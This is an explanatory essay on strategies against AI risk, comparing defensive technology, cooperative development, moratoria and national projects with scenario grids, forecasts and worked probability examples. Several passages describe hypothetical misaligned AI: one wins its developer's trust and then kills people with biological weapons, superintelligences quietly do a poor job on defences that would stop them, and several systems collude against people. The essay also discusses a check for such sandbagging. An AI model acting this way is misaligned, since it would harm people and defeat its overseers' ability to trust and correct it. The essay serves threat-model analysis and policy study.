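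This protection would cost far more than an attack. At $100 per person, equipment for eight billion people would cost $800 billion, or $80 billion a year if it lasted ten years. An attacker might spend less than $1 million. But the equipment could still be worth buying. If there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that would cost $20 trillion, the expected loss is $200 billion a year. The equipment pays for itself if it prevents more than 40% of that loss.

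### How long do defenders have?

Defenders have time to prepare between the arrival of the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when anyone can run one. That period usually ends with the release of an open-weight model, which people can download and use without the developer's permission. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, while AISI put the gap for hacking at four to seven months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so if the gap stayed within AISI's range, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would have followed between early August and early November.

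| Defence | Time it takes | Would four to seven months be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an urgent software patch | Days or weeks | Usually |
| Installing it on nearly every machine | Months or years | Only partly |
| Developing a vaccine as fast as Pfizer and BioNTech did for Covid | About 11 months from genetic sequence to British approval | No |
| Developing a vaccine in 100 days, an international target | Just over three months | Yes, but work starts only once the virus is known |
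| Fitting air filters in most buildings | Probably years | No |

A few extra months to patch software can make a large difference. Suppose a company takes one month to find and fix a flaw, and customers then patch half of the remaining machines every month. If attackers get the model after four months, 12.5% of the machines are still vulnerable, compared with 1.6% if they get it after seven.

Defenders rarely get to use the whole gap. If the developer spends two months of a four-month gap testing its model before letting the software company use it, half the machines will still be vulnerable when the gap ends. Vetted defenders therefore need access as early as possible, though the model could leak from any of them.

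Biology probably allows more time, since an attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill. But governments can't use a head start in AI to make a vaccine for a virus that doesn't exist yet. They would do better to use it to improve detection and clean air, which have to be in place before an attack. Defence can still be useful if they miss that deadline. An early abstract of Sandbrink's *Differential technology development* suggested that the approach may help even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

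### Cooperative development

Patches and filters won't be enough if the most powerful AI systems are unsafe. In cooperative development, leading developers share safety methods and warn one another about failures, and governments turn the best practices into rules for everyone. Careful developers use their newest systems to strengthen society's defences before less careful ones catch up. This approach doesn't require anyone to win the race or to permanently stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

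Strong defences work only if the "alignment tax", the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make its AI safe, is small. Suppose a careful company is two months ahead of a reckless one. If safety takes one month, the careful company stays ahead, and its AI can help protect everyone from its rival's. If safety takes five months, the reckless company has the most powerful AI in the world for three months. The careful company could give away its method, but a rival is much less likely to accept a five-month delay than a one-month delay. Rules are also harder to enforce when safety is expensive, because a $3 million fine may persuade a company to spend $1 million on safety, but not $1 billion.

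Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, wrote that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during an intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would need aligned AI, and he expects alignment to set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied that a six-month delay might be fine, because the need to build physical infrastructure would delay an AI takeover by years. His reply is more convincing for a takeover that needs factories and robots than for one that relies on hacking or persuasion.

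### Where defence could fail

Some attacks may have no affordable defence. Nobody has built a reliable shield against a large nuclear attack, and AI might help people invent other weapons that are just as hard to stop. Buterin would rather strengthen everyone's defences ("armor the sheep") than hunt down attackers, partly because a powerful AI could take over any surveillance system built to find them. Kokotajlo answers that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case. If he is right, some dangers will still require an authority that can find and stop attackers, which Buterin hoped to avoid.

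It can also be hard to tell in advance which technologies are defensive. A missile shield protects a country, but it may make that country more willing to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) lists this as one of five examples on which well-informed people can disagree. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who protects his own side before releasing a disease. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, because it could reduce other dangers.

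For AI, it may be more useful to ask who gets a tool first than whether the tool is defensive. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders if the software's makers get it six months before anyone else, but it helps attackers if a criminal steals it in the first week. Nielsen adds that the effects of existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, are often clear. He recommends that independent people regularly reassess newer ones.

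People buy too little protection because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose air filters cost an office owner $10,000, save the owner $4,000 in sick leave and save everyone else $20,000. The filters would save society more than they cost, but the owner would lose $6,000. A subsidy could fix this. Buterin also suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment legally liable if an AI takes over that equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

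Companies may profit from weak defences. In a fictional scenario from *The future of AI*, a study by the European think tank CFG, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a downloadable model. Hackers use the unrestricted versions to attack poorly protected businesses and local governments, and AI companies then sell small businesses the tools to defend themselves.

Misaligned AI is a harder problem because people may depend on it to build their defences. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI wins the trust of its developer and the US government, then kills most people with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the scenario lets only the attacker benefit from AI. He argues that a world able to cure ageing by 2029, as the scenario assumes, should also have much better defences against disease.

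Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with aligned superintelligence could build such defences in time. But if every superintelligence is misaligned, the systems designing the air filters and vaccines will be the ones planning the attack. They could work hard on most defences and quietly do a bad job on the few that would stop them. Having many developers might not help, because companies that use similar training methods and data may produce AI with the same faults, and several misaligned systems could cooperate against people.

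Davidson suggested that a company could check for this kind of sabotage by asking its AI and a group of human experts for separate lists of the 50 most promising defences. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts had found, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that staff who already trusted the AI would agree on what the omission meant, though he accepted that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and cared about defence. The check may therefore be least likely to work where staff trust the AI or care little about defence, which is where it is most needed.

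Defences protect even less against gradual disempowerment. A government with secure computers and clean air can still replace its workers with machines. Buterin wants developers to build AI as a tool for people rather than an independent agent, and later to connect it closely to human brains, so that superintelligence would be partly human. This is very speculative, and Nielsen notes that companies or governments might use brain implants to influence or dominate people.

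### Combining defence with other strategies

AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence may arrive before anyone can build all these defences, and Buterin found this objection especially compelling. He would start with liability laws. If convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would give the world the ability to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a message every week. The signatures would cover every such chip or none, so the bodies couldn't make an exception for a favoured country. A cut of one or two years would last three to six times as long as the gap Epoch AI estimated.

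Strong defences and limits on access can also each stop attacks that the other misses. If access limits stop nine in ten attacks and defences stop nine in ten of the rest, 1% succeed, compared with 10% under either alone. This assumes the two fail independently, which they wouldn't if the same misaligned AI ran both.

Defences such as patched software and clean air would keep protecting people after a treaty collapsed or a careful company lost its lead. They could also make a treaty less intrusive. If one hidden model could kill millions of people, inspectors would need to search almost everywhere, but they could leave ordinary laptops alone if society could withstand a few violations.

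## How do researchers compare strategies?

A treaty, a careful leader and strong defences would each suit a different future. A treaty is most attractive if nobody knows how to align powerful AI. Defences such as clean indoor air take years to install. Forecasters have had limited success predicting which future is coming. In Mühlbacher and Scoblic's study of AI predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus, yes-or-no questions had an average error score of 0.207. Perfect foresight would have scored 0, and answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. In a separate tournament on AI progress that Metaculus ran in 2019, the site's predictions only narrowly beat chance. Some researchers therefore use scenario planning, which tests a strategy against several plausible futures instead of relying on one prediction.

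### From parameters to scenarios

A scenario planner chooses some strategic parameters and a few possible values for each. The economist Anton Korinek used only one parameter, the arrival of AGI, and considered about 5 years, about 20 years, and business as usual. Anthropic divided alignment difficulty into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. Combining the two parameters gives nine scenarios, in which a planner may notice things that neither parameter shows alone. For instance, a later AGI usually looks safer, but someone who knew that alignment was easy might want AGI's benefits sooner.

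Each new parameter multiplies the number of scenarios. Hua and Belfield studied whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI developed. They used three values each for the main input to AI progress, the speed of that progress, the systems' capability and the number of leading developers, plus six possibilities for who the developers are and whether they compete. Together these produce 486 futures (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6). Hua and Belfield mostly examined one parameter at a time, which kept the work manageable but could hide effects that appear only in combination.

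Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, described AI scenarios using 14 parameters, which give 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter, then used General Morphological Analysis to remove combinations whose parts don't fit together. For example, if experts judged a sudden leap in capability incompatible with dozens of developers staying level with one another, and each of those two parameters had three values, that judgement would remove a ninth of the combinations, or about 1.7 million. The researchers ended up with four scenarios that represent the main clusters of expert opinion: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

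These scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' answers, which can change with the wording of a question. The method may still work better than asking for predictions directly, because experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may agree about what would follow if it came soon. But 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and it isn't clear that experts agree about most of them.

Another approach is to map causes. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah to show how the main hypotheses and disagreements about AI risk affect one another. The map has 26 main parameters, each with its own smaller model, and software that can combine probability estimates. A planner can represent a policy as a change to one parameter and follow the effects. For example, better security makes theft less likely, which helps the leader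 stay ahead and leaves more time for safety tests.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) did something similar with fault trees, which engineers use to show what combinations of failures would cause an accident. Even without numbers, these diagrams help two people find the exact link they disagree about, but people may not notice when a link is missing. Safety engineers have moved away from simple chains of cause and effect because accidents in complex systems often come from interactions that nobody had drawn.

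### Three strategies on one grid

In 2024 Martin, Bullock and Katzke compared cooperative development, a global moratorium, and "strategic advantage", in which the United States and its allies race to a decisive lead through a national project. They asked how well each would work depending on how hard alignment is and how soon AI could fully replace a human remote worker.

Alignment is "easy" if current training methods are enough. It is "moderate" if experimental methods would work, such as inspecting what happens inside a model, and "hard" if it needs fundamentally new ideas or is impossible. The table simplifies the results.

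| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with strict oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Hard | Moratorium | Moratorium in most cases | Cooperative development |

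Cooperative development needs time, because governments have to write rules and millions of people have to adopt new defences. If time is short but alignment is manageable, misuse becomes the more urgent problem, and a single national project might keep dangerous AI away from criminals. If alignment is hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because the winner can't control what it has built. With more than 20 years left, the researchers would favour cooperative development even if alignment is hard, because somebody might invent a safer kind of AI, and campaigning early for a moratorium could use up political support before it was needed.

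Researchers also consider how easily the world could switch strategies. Governments that begin with cooperation can tighten the rules until they amount to a moratorium. Leaving a national project is much harder, because rivals will have started racing too. Countries could end a moratorium and return to cooperation, but if chips had improved in the meantime, AI might advance very quickly. This favours starting with cooperation when the future is unclear.

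Each cell in the grid gives the best strategy only for someone who already knows how hard alignment is and how much time is left. Martin and colleagues also assume that all three strategies are possible, although they think a moratorium would be the hardest to achieve and cooperative development the easiest.

### Choosing without knowing how hard alignment is

A LessWrong commenter objected to the comparison, arguing that cooperative development is best only if alignment is almost certainly easy. Even a modest chance of hard alignment would favour a moratorium, in the commenter's view, because misaligned AI would do so much more harm than a delay. One of the researchers agreed that fully accounting for uncertainty would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium, but warned that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome, since careful developers might lose their lead and somebody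 else might build misaligned AI before any defences existed.

An invented example shows how much each point matters. Suppose a country can either race or seek a treaty, with the following chances of catastrophe.

| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 60% |
| Seek a treaty | 10% | 35% |

Compared with racing, seeking a treaty adds 5 percentage points of risk if alignment is easy and removes 25 if it is hard. The possible reduction is five times the possible increase, so the treaty is better once the chance of hard alignment exceeds one in six. If that chance is 10%, the risk is 10.5% with racing and 12.5% with the treaty. If it is 30%, the risk is 21.5% with racing and 17.5% with the treaty. A leader who thinks alignment will probably be easy may therefore still lower the risk by seeking a treaty.

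The answer depends heavily on whether the treaty would hold. The 35% risk under hard alignment in the table could come from a treaty with a 60% chance of holding, if the risk is 15% when it holds and 65% when it collapses. The next table changes only the chance that it holds.

| Chance that the treaty holds | Risk if alignment is hard | Seeking a treaty is better if the chance of hard alignment is above |
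|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 11% |
| 60% | 35% | 17% |
| 30% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 60% | Never better |

The reader's argument works if the treaty has a reasonable chance of succeeding. If the treaty would almost certainly collapse, the researcher's warning matters more, and racing is at least as good as pursuing the treaty, no matter how hard alignment is.

The same example can be used to estimate the value of research. Suppose again that the chance of hard alignment is 30%, so the treaty is the better choice, with a risk of 17.5%. If the country could first find out how hard alignment is, it would race if alignment was easy and seek a treaty if it was hard. Its average risk would then be 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 35%, or 14%. Finding out would therefore lower the risk by 3.5 percentage points, provided the answer came before racing had made a treaty impossible. Information that could not change the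 country's choice would not lower the risk at all. Scenario planning can therefore help forecasters decide which questions to work on.

### Where timelines and takeoff stand

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier, and the gap between optimistic and pessimistic ones has narrowed, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. But they still cover all three columns of the 2024 grid. The table takes company leaders' forecasts from that review and the others from Metaculus's question list from July 2026 and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* from June 2026.

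| Who is predicting | What they are predicting | Date | Column of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI companies | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 | Under 5 years |
| Metaculus forecasters | The first general AI system | October 2032 | 5 to 20 years |
| Superforecasters | AGI | Median 2047 | Over 20 years |
| The institute's expert panel | AGI | Median 2050 | Over 20 years |

The disagreement is partly about definitions. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Company leaders know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, but they have a commercial reason to sound confident. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

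Measurements of current models support shorter timelines, but they are becoming harder to make. METR tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. By May the best model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

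The speed of takeoff depends largely on how much AI accelerates AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, according to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

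Outside evidence is less dramatic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI's index of the best models' general capability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration. AI is doing much more of the work at the leading companies, but by late 2026 this had not visibly made the models improve faster. The effect could be delayed, or human judgement could still be limiting progress.

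*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises decision-makers not to wait for experts to agree, which may not happen until events settle the question. It recommends measures that are useful in many scenarios, starting with those that are quick to carry out, because many slower preparations would not be ready on the shortest timelines.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

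Even an excellent strategy is useless if nobody powerful wants to carry it out, so Greenblatt ranks five plans by how much political will they need and how much lead time they provide for safety work. Plan A (international cooperation) gives ten years, Plan B (action by the US government) one to three years, and Plan C (a careful leading company) two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company tries to reduce the risk with limited computing power and little support from its leaders. Plan E describes a situation in which almost nobody is making a dedicated effort.

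He estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but recommends working mainly on Plans C and D because he also considers how likely each situation is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of ending up in Plan A is 5% and in Plan D is 40%. If a year's work could cut the risk within either plan by two percentage points, work on Plan A would reduce the total risk by 0.1 percentage points and work on Plan D would reduce it by 0.8.

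The same reasoning can also favour campaigning for political will. By Greenblatt's estimates, moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would cut the risk of takeover by 68 percentage points. A campaign that made this shift two percentage points more likely would therefore cut the risk by almost 1.4 points, more than the technical work in the example. His recommendation is strongest if such campaigns rarely succeed, or if the people choosing their work are engineers who would be bad at politics.

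His estimates cover only AI takeover. A government project under Plan B might reduce that risk but still be a poor choice if it made a war or a coup much more likely.

### Four situations rated for danger

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI consider several dangers at once and describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the first, the world builds an "off switch" and then halts the most advanced development. In the second, a US national project seeks control over AI worldwide. In the third, called light-touch, companies make most of the decisions. In the fourth, called threat of sabotage, countries hold back because they expect rivals to attack their projects. The table shows Barnett and Scher's ratings.

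| Situation | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt's rating is at least as good as every other situation's in every column, so it comes out best however much weight a reader gives to each danger. But the ratings cover only how dangerous each situation would be if it came about. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately, as a drawback, so someone who accepts every rating could still support a different strategy because a halt seems too hard to achieve.

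They respond to this problem by first proposing only an off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments could build it without agreeing on when to use it, and it would also help against terrorism. This is a sensible first step for anyone unsure about a halt, because the equipment might take years to build. However, they acknowledge some risk that a government would abuse the off switch.

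They argue that too much has to go right for the national project to succeed. The United States would have to stay ahead, keep its AI away from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an 80% chance, given success in the others, the whole project would have a 21% chance. The problem with the threat of sabotage is that security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals from stealing AI, but weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening and interfere.

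*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking for the strategy that depends on the fewest conditions, and interprets Barnett and Scher's analysis as showing that the halt is that strategy. Counting conditions helps identify fragile plans, but some conditions are much harder to meet than others. A halt might need the United States and China to keep an agreement for decades. If the chance of that were only 15%, the halt would be less likely to succeed than the national project, whose seven conditions are easier to meet.

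MIRI restated the argument in April 2026 and called a global halt "the only sufficient response". It also argued that a halt after a successful national project would leave one country with overwhelming power, creating a greater risk of permanent authoritarian rule than if many countries had built the off switch together.

### Writing a plan out as a story

Grids and ratings can make a plan look complete when nobody has worked out the details. Barnett and Scher found earlier descriptions of the main strategies so vague that they worried about misrepresenting those strategies. Writers of a detailed scenario have to say who acts, when, and with what resources, which gives critics specific claims to check.

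*AI 2040*, for example, had to specify how fast computing power would grow during a long delay. Forethought could then work out how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal collapsed, and suggested limiting chips first. A short statement in favour of "international cooperation" would not have exposed this problem.

A detailed story is a poor prediction, though. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all of them will happen is about 12%. Each added detail makes the story less likely, even though readers may find it more believable. This matters less if the story is used to test a plan, because a plan that fails in one plausible future has a weakness worth fixing even if that future is unlikely.

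A scenario in which a plan succeeds is weaker evidence than one in which it fails, because the writers decide what happens. One reader of *AI 2040* called its assumption of consistently good American decisions far-fetched. Another asked how the plan would change if AI self-improvement slowed or stalled. In a harder test, a critic would choose what goes wrong, such as a president who stops cooperating in the third year, and the plan's supporters would write what happens next.

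### Three filters for rejecting plans

Alex Amadori proposes a quicker test in *The Three Filters*. Any plan for superintelligence has to avoid an all-out war between nuclear powers, misaligned AI that kills everyone, and a "nightmare singleton", which is a permanent dictatorship with total control. He rejects a plan if it leaves even one of them unaddressed. Amadori works for ControlAI, which campaigns for international limits on superintelligence, though he presents the essay as his own views.

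Amadori's argument starts from the pressure to cut corners. If superintelligence gives its owner total power, a country about to lose the race may believe that defeat would end its existence. He expects such a country to go beyond sabotaging data centres, perhaps by attacking its rival's power grid, backing a coup or invading. Competition also encourages companies to make AI only as safe as customers demand. An engineer may use AI that sometimes cheats if they usually catch it, but nobody knows how such a system will behave when it takes over AI research.

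Amadori argues that plans relying entirely on technical safety fail because an aligned superintelligence could still obey a dictator, and the race to build it could still start a war. He thinks helping a responsible company win would also fail, because he expects a government to take over the company before it finishes or a rival to steal its work. He thinks a national race to superintelligence fails all three filters. He proposes that countries slow or stop progress together while the public learns enough about the danger to support them.

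The filters are useful for catching plans that solve one problem and ignore the others. They are less useful for choosing between imperfect plans, because a 2% chance of war and a 60% chance may both count as failure. A plan that fails on its own may also be a necessary part of a better one. For example, Amadori argues that alignment research improves AI's capabilities faster than its safety, but his own approach would still need that research before anyone could build superintelligence.

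He also tests coordination less severely than the alternatives. A treaty could lead to war if one country attacked another for breaking it, and the body that enforced it could become the dictatorship he fears. These dangers may be smaller than those of a race, but a pass-or-fail test can't show whether they are, because that is a judgement about probabilities.

### How much can these comparisons show?

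Most of the inputs are guesses. Barnett and Scher's ratings come from their own analysis, and Greenblatt's percentages are one person's estimates. Such guesses can still be useful if the same strategy is best across the whole range of estimates that reasonable people accept. In the treaty example, someone who thought the treaty was at least 60% likely to hold would seek it whether they put the chance that alignment is hard at 20% or 80%. Someone unsure whether the treaty's chance of holding was 10% or 60% could not rely on the calculation in the same way.

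The result of a comparison also depends on which strategies and dangers it includes. Martin and colleagues say they don't try to address every social or economic problem, and none of Barnett and Scher's columns specifically covers people losing influence to obedient AI. Both comparisons mostly treat strategies as alternatives, although a country could seek a treaty and install air filters at the same time. Such a combination might do better than any single strategy in the table.

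Researchers may also describe strategies they dislike unfavourably. MIRI restates defensive acceleration as "developing advanced military weapons" to defend against adversaries, but Buterin mainly proposes measures such as air filters, disease detection and secure software. A reader who knew only MIRI's description would probably think the strategy much more dangerous. Comparisons would be fairer if each strategy's supporters described it and somebody else rated it.

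The hardest problem is that strategies change the parameters used to choose them. Suppose a government expects powerful AI in six years and starts a national project that brings it forward to four. Racing looks best on the 2024 grid when timelines are that short, so the government may conclude that it was right to race, even though its own project shortened the timeline. A moratorium lengthens timelines, which makes cooperation work better. Martin and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn that starting a national project too early would speed up AI and worsen the arms race. A fair comparison would estimate the total risk under each strategy, including its effects on timelines, alignment research and rivals' behaviour.
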